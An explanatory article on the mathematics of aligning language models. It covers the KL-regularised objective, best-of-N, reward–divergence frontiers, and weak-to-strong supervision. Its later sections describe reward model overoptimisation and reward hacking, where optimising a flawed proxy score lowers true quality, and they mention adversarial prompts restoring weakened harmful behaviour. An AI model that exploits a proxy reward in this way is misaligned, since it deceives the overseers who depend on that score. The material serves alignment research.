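# Theoretical limits of aligning large language models, and whether weak supervisors can train stronger models

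## Alignment as changing a probability distribution

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. The resulting model can write essays and code, but also abuse, falsehoods and dangerous advice, because predicting the next word of a web page is a different task from following instructions helpfully and safely. Alignment means making the model's responses fit what people want. The best-known technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), began in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and researchers soon applied it to text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at the AI company OpenAI used it to turn the model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Their human raters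 preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) to that of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

Alignment practice developed well ahead of theory. In *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theoretical results on language models, Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can guarantee mathematically that a model will not behave harmfully, and how weak supervisors could reliably control models stronger than themselves. Most of the mathematics on the first question, and some of it on the second, simplifies the model to a probability distribution.

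### Responses, preferences and rewards

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses $\pi_{\text{base}}$ for the base model, meaning the model before alignment training. In practice, this model has usually already been trained on some example answers. Alignment moves probability from some responses to others, which produces the aligned model.

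To know which way to move it, developers collect preference data. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which the contractors ranked from best to worst. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give each response a single number. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write as

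$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher than its rival should win about 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Only differences in reward matter, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices.

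Theorists distinguish a gold reward, which measures exactly what people want from a response, from a proxy reward, which is the reward model's learned and imperfect score. Nobody has a gold reward, so developers optimise the proxy. The raters at OpenAI agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models trained on some raters' choices predicted the choices of the others with 69.6% accuracy. The proxy therefore generalised fairly well to new raters, though it could hardly be more exact than the judgments it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

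There are two common ways to use a reward model. In RLHF, the language model produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each adjustment. Best-of-N draws N responses from the base model, without training it further, and keeps the one with the highest reward. This also defines a new distribution over responses, and *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives its exact form. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower, best-of-N returns $y$ with probability $F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$, provided no two responses tie.

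### The standard objective and its solution

Training a language model only to maximise reward ruins it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring response. This collapse would happen even with a gold reward, because the objective gives no credit for variety. A proxy reward makes the problem worse because its scores are most reliable on text similar to its training data, and maximising them moves the model towards responses that are scored too highly.

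The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Its measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}.$$

This divergence is the average, over responses from the aligned model, of the log of the ratio of the aligned model's probability to the base model's. It is zero when the two distributions are the same, positive otherwise, and infinite if the aligned model can produce a response that the base model gives probability zero. Researchers want it small because, in their experience, a model that stays close to its base keeps most of the base's abilities. This is a rule of thumb, since the divergence does not measure ability directly.

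The standard objective combines the two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}).$$

The number $\lambda > 0$ determines how heavily the objective penalizes departures from the base model. One can instead fix a KL budget, the largest divergence allowed, and maximize reward within it; a small $\lambda$ corresponds to a large budget. The objective is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct (*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, 2026).

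It has an exact solution. Multiply each base probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, then divide by the total so that the results sum to one:

$$\pi_{\lambda}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a short proof for a finite set of responses. Solve the formula above for $r$ and substitute it into the objective. For any candidate model $\pi$ the objective becomes

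$$\lambda \log Z(x) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\lambda).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\lambda$. Therefore $\pi_\lambda$ is the unique solution, and any other model's objective value is lower by exactly $\lambda$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_\lambda$.

The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics and to control theory work from the 2000s, and notes that language model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and colleagues prefer to read it as Bayesian updating, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the evidence. Their reading separates two ways developers may fail: they may choose the wrong target distribution because the reward is wrong, or choose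 the right one and never reach it. The second is a real risk because nobody can sum over every possible response to compute $Z$, and PPO only approximates the solution, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. A theorem about $\pi_\lambda$ therefore describes the best that training could do with a given reward, and actual training may do worse.

### Three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and set $\lambda = 1$.

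| Response | Base probability | Reward | $e^{\text{reward}}$ | Product | Aligned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

The products add up to $Z \approx 1.75$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the last column. Mean reward rises from 0.35 to 0.81, with a KL divergence of about 0.25. The best response is now four times as likely as before, but A, the worst, is still the most likely because its initial probability was so much higher.

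Halving the penalty to $\lambda = 0.5$ changes the aligned probabilities to about 0.13, 0.35 and 0.52. Mean reward rises by a little over half a point, to 1.38, while the divergence more than quadruples, to 1.11. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the probability of C approaches 1, the mean reward approaches 2, and the divergence approaches log 20, or about 3.0.

Response A's probability stays above zero for any finite reward and any positive $\lambda$, because $e^{r/\lambda}$ is always positive. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it is about three in a hundred million. The solution therefore has the same support as the base model, where the support is the set of responses with probability above zero. Korbak and colleagues mention a different target, which assigns probability zero to every text containing a forbidden word and keeps the relative probabilities of the remaining texts unchanged. The standard objective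 with finite rewards does not produce this target.

On the same example with N = 3, best-of-N returns A only if all three draws are A, which has probability 0.34. It returns B with probability 0.51 and C with probability 0.14. The mean reward is 0.80 and the divergence is about 0.28, both slightly worse than for the exact solution, but best-of-N requires no training.

### What a guarantee covers

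A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including inputs chosen by an adversary. An average-case guarantee holds on average over a stated distribution of inputs, such as the prompts customers send in an ordinary week. Beirami and colleagues prove one of each. For every prompt, the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model is at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so the same bound holds for the average over any collection of prompts. (For N = 3 the bound is 0.43, above the 0.28 in the example.) An average-case guarantee does not imply a worst-case one. A model that answers one prompt in a million harmfully performs very well on average, but a person who finds that prompt can send it repeatedly.

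A similar distinction applies to negative results. Some theorems show that no method exists, even with unlimited time and computing power. Others show only that no efficient method exists, which usually means that the running time of any method must grow faster than every fixed power of the input's length. For example, trying every possible divisor will always break a large number into its prime factors, but for the numbers that protect internet traffic it would take far longer than anyone could wait. Proofs that no efficient method exists commonly rely on an unproven assumption that some particular problem, such as factoring, is hard.

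These distinctions determine how useful a theorem is to someone running a real system. Even if no method can make a model safe on every input, some method might still make it safe on nearly all of them. That may be enough when users write ordinary prompts, but not when someone is deliberately searching for the inputs that still fail.

### When the supervisor knows less than the model

Everything so far assumes that people can tell a good response from a bad one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) doubt that this will remain true in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. Their example is a future assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably judge whether the code does what the user intended, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly.

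Mathematics has since supplied a real case. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, which he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof consists of roughly 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. No human could digest a proof of that length. The non-profit that develops Lean ran its checker on the code and declared "full confidence" in the result. OpenAI had meanwhile released hundreds of other mathematical results, and Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* describes mathematicians scrambling to work out which were correct and which mattered. Mathematics is also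 a favourable case, because a computer can check a formal proof. No comparable check exists for whether a program serves its user's purpose or whether a piece of advice is honest.

In the three-response example, suppose C is an excellent answer whose merit the human raters cannot see, so they give it a reward of 0 instead of the gold reward of 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the aligned probabilities become about 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03. Because the formula correctly applies the raters' mistaken reward, training makes the best answer less likely than it was in the base model.

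Nobody can yet test directly how well people can supervise a model far more capable than themselves across the board, so Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the people with a smaller model. Their terms have become standard. The weak supervisor is the less capable model or person whose labels train a more capable model. In most of their experiments, it is a small model trained on correct labels. The strong student is the more capable model that trains on the supervisor's labels, including the errors. To measure how much those errors reduce performance, they separately train the same strong model on correct labels and call its performance the strong ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60% on a test and the strong ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 60% does no better than its supervisor, while one that scores 90% does as well as it would have with correct labels.

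A strong student model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels could learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes, since it is trained to reproduce those labels. But the student may have already learned the relevant skill during pretraining, in which case the labels only need to bring it out. Researchers call this elicitation, as distinct from teaching the model something new. When a student outperforms its supervisor, they call it weak-to-strong generalization, which was common in OpenAI's experiments.

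Monteiro Paes and colleagues hold that anyone can compute the best achievable alignment from the base model and a reward, while other researchers think the preference target itself sets the limit. Gan and colleagues cite an argument by Wolf and co-workers that adversarial prompts can bring back behaviour that alignment has only weakened. Some theorists go further and deny that any outside check can certify a model, while others look for narrower guarantees that they can prove. On supervision, some researchers are hopeful that weak labels are enough, and there are theorems on when a student must outperform its supervisor. Others argue that students inherit their supervisors' blind spots, or propose making the supervisor stronger. Much of the disagreement is over whether training removes harmful behaviour or only makes it rarer, and whether strong models hold the wanted knowledge in a form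 that imperfect labels can elicit.

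## The case that the best achievable alignment can be computed

Developers usually compare alignment methods by the reward each one gains at the same KL divergence from the base model. This ranks existing methods but doesn't show how much better a future one could do. In work published at Apple in May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that anyone with a base model and a reward model can estimate the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence before training anything, because the exact solution of the standard objective has a definite mean reward and a definite divergence. Developers can then check how far a real method falls short of that trade-off.

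### The gain as a sum of two divergences

Taking logarithms of the formula for the aligned model $\pi_\lambda$ and rearranging gives the reward of any response in terms of the two models:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\lambda(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

Now average both sides over responses from the aligned model. The left side becomes the mean reward after alignment, and the average log ratio is by definition a KL divergence:

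$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

Averaging over responses from the base model instead gives the mean reward before alignment. The ratio is then upside down compared with the definition of the divergence, so a minus sign appears:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[r] = -\lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) + \lambda \log Z(x).$$

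Subtracting one from the other removes the incalculable $Z$:

$$\text{gain} = \lambda \left[\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\lambda \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_\lambda) \,\right].$$

Statisticians call the sum in brackets the Jeffreys divergence. Its two parts usually differ because one averages the log ratio over the aligned model's responses and the other over the base model's.

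In the three-response example with $\lambda = 1$, the two divergences are 0.252 and 0.209. Their sum, 0.461, equals the rise in mean reward from 0.350 to 0.811. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the divergences are 1.106 and 0.963, and half their sum, 1.035, again equals the rise in mean reward.

No other model with the same KL divergence from the base as $\pi_\lambda$ can gain more, because it would then score higher on the standard objective, which $\pi_\lambda$ maximizes. Varying $\lambda$ therefore gives the largest gain available at each level of KL divergence. The proof makes no assumption about how rewards are distributed, except that the averages are finite.

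### Predicting the gain from the base model

As it stands the identity is circular, because computing the divergences requires the optimally aligned model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get round this by rewriting the gain as a covariance under the base model:

$$\text{gain} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left( r,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{Z} \right).$$

The second quantity in the covariance is the factor by which alignment multiplies a response's probability. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the factors are 0.57 for A, 1.55 for B and 4.22 for C. The mean reward after alignment is the sum of each response's base probability times its reward times its factor, $0.25 \times 1 \times 1.55 + 0.05 \times 2 \times 4.22 = 0.81$, a gain of 0.46 over the base mean of 0.35. If every response the base model produces for a prompt earns the same reward, the covariance is zero and no choice of $\lambda$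 can raise the mean reward.

In practice, one draws $n$ responses to a prompt from the base model, scores them with the reward model, and replaces the exact averages with sample averages. The same scores can be used to estimate the KL divergence, which equals the mean aligned reward divided by $\lambda$, minus $\log Z$. Repeating the calculation for many values of $\lambda$ gives the whole frontier without any training. The reward and KL estimates are proven to approach the true values as $n$ grows, but the proofs don't establish how fast. In the experiments, about a thousand responses per prompt were usually enough.

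The exception is a small $\lambda$, for which the estimate depends on a few very high-scoring responses. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the weight $e^{r/\lambda}$ is about 22,000 times as large for C as for B, so the aligned model returns C almost every time. But a sample of ten base responses contains no C about 60% of the time. B is then the best response in the sample, and the aligned model's estimated reward is about 1 instead of 2. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report the same bias in their data, where small samples gave a frontier that was too low and ended at too small a divergence. It ended there because the divergence estimated from $n$ responses compares a reweighted sample with an evenly weighted one, and so can't exceed $\log n$. For 10,000 responses the limit is 9.21, whatever the true divergence.

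### The square-root law

Earlier work had suggested a simpler rule. Gao and co-workers found in 2023 that the reward being optimised rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, both for reinforcement learning and for best-of-N. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved an upper bound of this form:

$$\text{gain} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})}.$$

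The bound requires the base model's rewards to be sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues call this bound non-achievable and say that their identity disproves the square-root scaling. Their own identity shows that this claim is too strong.

Suppose the base model's rewards follow a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a normal density by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescaling gives another normal density with the same variance and a mean higher by $\sigma^2/\lambda$. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal variance is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which here is $\sigma^2/2\lambda^2$ in both directions. The two directions sum to a Jeffreys divergence of $\sigma^2/\lambda^2$, and multiplying by $\lambda$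 gives a gain of $\sigma^2/\lambda$. In terms of the KL divergence, this gain is exactly $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}}$. The old law is therefore a special case of the new identity, and normally distributed rewards reach the bound at every budget.

For sub-Gaussian rewards in general, the upper bound follows from a fact in the previous section: no model's value on the standard objective exceeds $\lambda \log Z$. Subtracting the base mean from both sides and applying the sub-Gaussian condition gives

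$$\text{gain} \le \lambda\, \mathrm{KL} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}$$

for any model and any positive $\lambda$. The right side is smallest at $\lambda = \sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\, \mathrm{KL}}$.

The bound can be loose. In the three-response example, shifting the rewards to lie between −1 and 1 leaves the aligned model unchanged and allows $\sigma = 1$. At $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 0.71, while the true gain is 0.46. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the bound rises to 2.45, but the largest possible gain, achieved by always returning C, is 1.65.

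The square-root law can fail altogether when rewards have heavier tails. If base rewards follow an exponential distribution with variance 1, a gain of $g$ requires a KL divergence of only $g - \log(1+g)$, so large gains grow almost in proportion to the divergence. A gain of 5 requires a divergence of 3.2, compared with 12.5 for a normal distribution of the same variance. Mroueh had already pointed out that the square root comes from the tails of the base model's rewards and that no better algorithm can avoid it. The Jeffreys identity replaces a bound that depends on those tails with the exact gain for any distribution.

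### What best-of-N costs in divergence

Comparing best-of-N with the frontier requires knowing the KL divergence of best-of-N from the base model. For years researchers treated the upper bound $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 1.84 at $N = 16$, as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues showed that this bound can exceed the true value by an arbitrarily large amount.

Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one good and one bad. As $N$ grows, best-of-N returns the good answer almost every time. Its divergence approaches $\log 2$, about 0.69, and never exceeds it, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that $N$ draws almost never include the same one twice, as is often the case for long open-ended answers. On prompts like "What is the capital of France?", where draws often repeat, Beirami and colleagues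 found the formula clearly too high at $N$ of about 20. Mroueh extended the upper bound to more realistic rewards and showed that it becomes an equality when rewards vary continuously and no two responses have the same reward.

Published plots that relied on the formula overstated how far best-of-N moves from the base model, so its real trade-off is at least as good as they show. Beirami and colleagues also proposed a better estimate, computed from the base model's probability for the response that best-of-N returns. They conjecture that on average this estimate never falls below the true divergence. Tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with this, but there is no proof.

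The comparison can again be made exactly when rewards are normally distributed. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The optimal model with the same divergence of 1.84 gains 1.92 standard deviations, so best-of-16 achieves 92% of the largest possible gain. For $N = 100$ the figure is 93%. Best-of-N does so well partly because both methods favour high-scoring responses in a similar way, and increasing $N$ has a similar effect to decreasing $\lambda$.

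### Real methods against the frontier

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the theory on summarization and safety. For summarization, they used Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. The reward model was another Pythia-1B, trained on people's choices between pairs of summaries. For safety, they used Zephyr-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, with prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset written to draw out harmful answers. The reward model was a second Zephyr-7B, trained on pairwise safety preferences.

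They estimated each frontier from 10,000 base responses per prompt. They ran best-of-N with $N$ up to 10,000, using the improved estimate of its divergence, and compared it with PPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others sampled for the same prompt. Both PPO and GRPO are sensitive to their settings, so the researchers tried 13 configurations of each for safety and 15 of each for summarization. The table gives the highest reward gain within the range of divergences that the estimated frontier covers.

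| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-N | Best GRPO run | Best PPO run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Zephyr-7B | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summarization, Pythia-1B | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

Best-of-N reached 98% of the estimated limit on safety and more than 99% on summarization. GRPO reached about three quarters of the limit on both tasks. PPO did about as well as GRPO on safety but reached only 55% on summarization. That summarization run was so noisy that the researchers instead plotted a steadier one, which had a gain of 0.187. Best-of-N also stayed close to the frontier at smaller divergences, while both reinforcement learning methods were well below it throughout.

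The agreement is weaker evidence at the far end of the curves. The safety frontier stops at a divergence of 9.14, just under the maximum of 9.21 that 10,000 samples allow. Near that maximum, almost all the weight falls on the highest-scoring response in each sample, so the "theoretical limit" is practically the same as best-of-10,000 and the two numbers could hardly differ much. The middle of the curve is better evidence, because the frontier estimated from 1,000 responses nearly coincides with the one estimated from 10,000 over most of the range.

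Best-of-N was already known to perform well. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) notes that the exact optimum beats every other method by definition, yet best-of-N often beats more sophisticated methods that try to reach that optimum. Its theory covers very large $N$ and, according to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, relies on simplified language and reward models. Their own work measures the frontier at every budget for models that people actually use.

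The paper takes the poor showing of PPO and GRPO as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning. The data fit that reading, but a simpler cause also contributes. Best-of-N generates up to 10,000 answers to each prompt and keeps the best one, while reinforcement learning must find a single set of parameters that works for all prompts, and the trained model then answers each prompt in one attempt. KL divergence does not measure this difference in computation. A company serving millions of users might sensibly accept three quarters of the possible gain to avoid generating 10,000 answers to every prompt.

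Both models are also small and date from 2023, and the experiments involve short answers, so they don't test whether PPO and GRPO fall equally far short on today's much larger models or on long chains of reasoning. People didn't judge the results either. The same learned reward model both guided each method and measured its success, so the experiments treat that model's score as if it were the gold reward. They show how efficiently each method raises the score, but whether the higher-scoring summaries are better, or the higher-scoring answers safer, depends on how well the reward model reflects what people want.

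### Responses the base model almost never gives

The frontier is estimated from samples of the base model's responses, so it is unreliable when a very good response is rare. Suppose that ordinary responses to a prompt have slightly different rewards between 0 and 1, but one response in a million has a reward of 1,000. With a KL budget of 1.84, the optimal model could return the exceptional response about one time in six. Best-of-16 has nearly the same divergence but returns it only 16 times in a million. A sample of 10,000 responses will miss it 99% of the time, and the estimated frontier will then agree closely with best-of-N even though both are far below the true limit. The example is artificial, but it shows that best-of-N's near-optimality, which has been found for particular rewards and base models, is not guaranteed in general.

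Theorists describe how well a base model produces the responses one wants in terms of coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it against a target model $\pi^*$ that gives good responses:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\!\left[ \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the target always gives one particular response, $C$ is one divided by the base model's probability of giving that response. $C$ is 20 for response C in the three-response example, and a million for the exceptional response above.

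Their results concern any method that draws responses from a fixed base model and can see only each response's probability and its score from the reward model. Best-of-N belongs to this class, as do more elaborate ways of choosing among samples. Huang and colleagues prove that, once $N$ is large enough compared with $C$, best-of-N falls short of the target's true reward by no more than about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N},$$

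leaving out constants and logarithms and taking rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The term $C/N$ is the price of coverage: a target that is a thousand times harder to reach needs roughly a thousand times as many samples. The other term comes from errors in the reward model, whose typical size on base responses is $\varepsilon$, and it grows with $N$.

Cleverer selection cannot remove the dependence on coverage. For every selection method, there are problems on which the shortfall is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, however many samples it draws. Huang and colleagues also show that when the number of samples $N$ is below about $1/\varepsilon$, there are problems on which every method falls short by roughly $1/N$, even with good coverage. These are worst-case results, so a particular prompt may be much easier. But if one response in a million is acceptable, a method that keeps drawing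 until it finds one will need a million draws on average.

Knowing the formula for the optimum, $\pi_\lambda$, does not help either, because sampling from it may take too much computation. One can sample from it exactly by drawing base responses and accepting each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, but the expected number of draws equals the largest factor by which alignment multiplies any response's probability. Huang and colleagues point out that, in general, this factor grows exponentially as $\lambda$ shrinks.

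These sampling results don't limit reinforcement learning in the same way, because it changes the model during training. Rewarding a partly successful response can make a fully successful one more common later. But the KL budget still applies. Turning a one-in-a-million response into the model's standard answer requires a divergence of 13.8, well beyond the range of the Apple experiments. And if the model never produces even a partial success, the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

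How close best-of-N comes to the optimum also depends on how performance is measured. Huang and colleagues found that it can be suboptimal even with the best choice of $N$, and they designed a more cautious method that achieves the best possible guarantee. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that this result depends on using mean reward. They instead use the win rate, which is the probability that a response beats one drawn from the base model, counting ties as half. They prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is optimal if the reward model orders most pairs of base responses correctly. They also report that it mostly outperformed the more cautious method in practice. Too large an $N$ can still do harm.

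A narrow victory and a huge one count equally toward the win rate. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate of best-of-N is at most $N/(N+1)$, and close to that when individual responses are improbable. Best-of-16 can therefore win about 94% of comparisons without finding the response with a reward of 1,000, in which case it misses almost all of the possible gain in mean reward. Sriraman and Block prefer the win rate because people usually supply only comparisons, and they doubt that a true numerical reward exists beyond the preference ordering. The Jeffreys identity gives the maximum gain in units of that numerical reward.

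## The case that the preference target sets the limit

If best-of-N already comes close to the reward–KL frontier, a better optimiser can add very little, and most of the room for improvement is in the proxy reward. A second group of researchers therefore looks for the limit in the preference target. Some study errors in the reward model. Others point out that people want different things, so even a perfect record of their choices may not correspond to any single reward.

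### Optimising past the point of improvement

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), from OpenAI, reports the classic measurements of how the gold reward changes as a proxy is optimised. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Then they optimised against each smaller model with best-of-N and with PPO, and scored the results with the large one.

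The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score climbed too, reached a peak, and then fell, which is what people mean by overoptimization. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold gain followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the initial benefit and $\beta$ sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at four times the divergence of the peak. The researchers chose this formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the result at $N = 60{,}000$, which is better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards.

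A KL penalty did not help in these experiments. It raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the gold score where it was, so its effect was the same as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. Doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem either. Direct preference optimisation adjusts the language model on the preference pairs themselves, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits the win rates of such methods, with GPT-4 as the judge. (A quadratic in $d$ fits them about as well.)

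More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, analyse a simplified world in which the gold reward of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

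where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ is the familiar square-root law. The other part comes from counting. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant, and the data reveal nothing about the rest. The best of $2pM$ normal draws lies at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2pM}$ above the average. A KL budget above $\log(1+2pM)$ therefore buys nothing more.

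Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They raised $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-N reached. Growth with $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted far better than growth with $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. It was hard to distinguish from growth with $\log M$, which fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, five hundred times as much data would raise it by only 40%. The theory is pessimistic in one respect, because it assumes independent rewards, so that a comparison gives no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalise. In both studies, a reward model stood in for people, and its preferences may be easier for another reward model to learn than human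 preferences.

### How an error in the reward grows

Monteiro Paes and colleagues use the exact solution of the standard objective to explain why the gold score falls. They consider the error, which is the proxy reward minus the gold reward. Replacing the gold reward with the proxy in the solution multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$, before rescaling. Rescaling cancels an error that is the same for every response, but an error that favours some responses over others has a larger effect as $\lambda$ shrinks.

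The three responses from the first section, A, B and C, have base probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and proxy rewards 0, 1 and 2. If C only looks good and its gold reward is 0, the same as A's, B is the best response.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Factor $e^{\text{error}/\lambda}$ for C | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | Mean gold reward with a correct proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
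| 1 | 7.4 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 1.38 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 1.91 | 0.08 | 0.95 |

The proxy reward rises throughout, while the gold reward rises and then drops below its starting value, as in the OpenAI curves. The factor in the second column grows exponentially, which is how Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the impact of the error. But the loss itself cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst gold rewards, and here it levels off at 1.

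A common remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and optimise their average score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that with $n$ reward models the expected gold reward approaches that of perfect alignment at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so a hundred models would cut the bound on the lost reward to a tenth of its value for one. The proof bounds this loss by a constant times the typical size of the error on base responses, then shows that averaging shrinks the error because independent errors partly cancel. It depends on the assumption that the errors average to zero across reward models for every response. If every reward model overrates C by 2 points, their average will too, no matter how many models are used.

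Reward models trained on the same comparisons from the same raters are likely to share such errors, for instance when all the raters believe confident nonsense. Eisenstein and colleagues found in experiments that reward model ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues leave systematic bias to future work. Their bound is also of limited use because its constant can be very large. For rewards between −1 and 1, the constant contains a factor that can be as large as $e^{2/\lambda}$, which is about 485 million at $\lambda = 0.1$, although the base model's probabilities can give a smaller factor.

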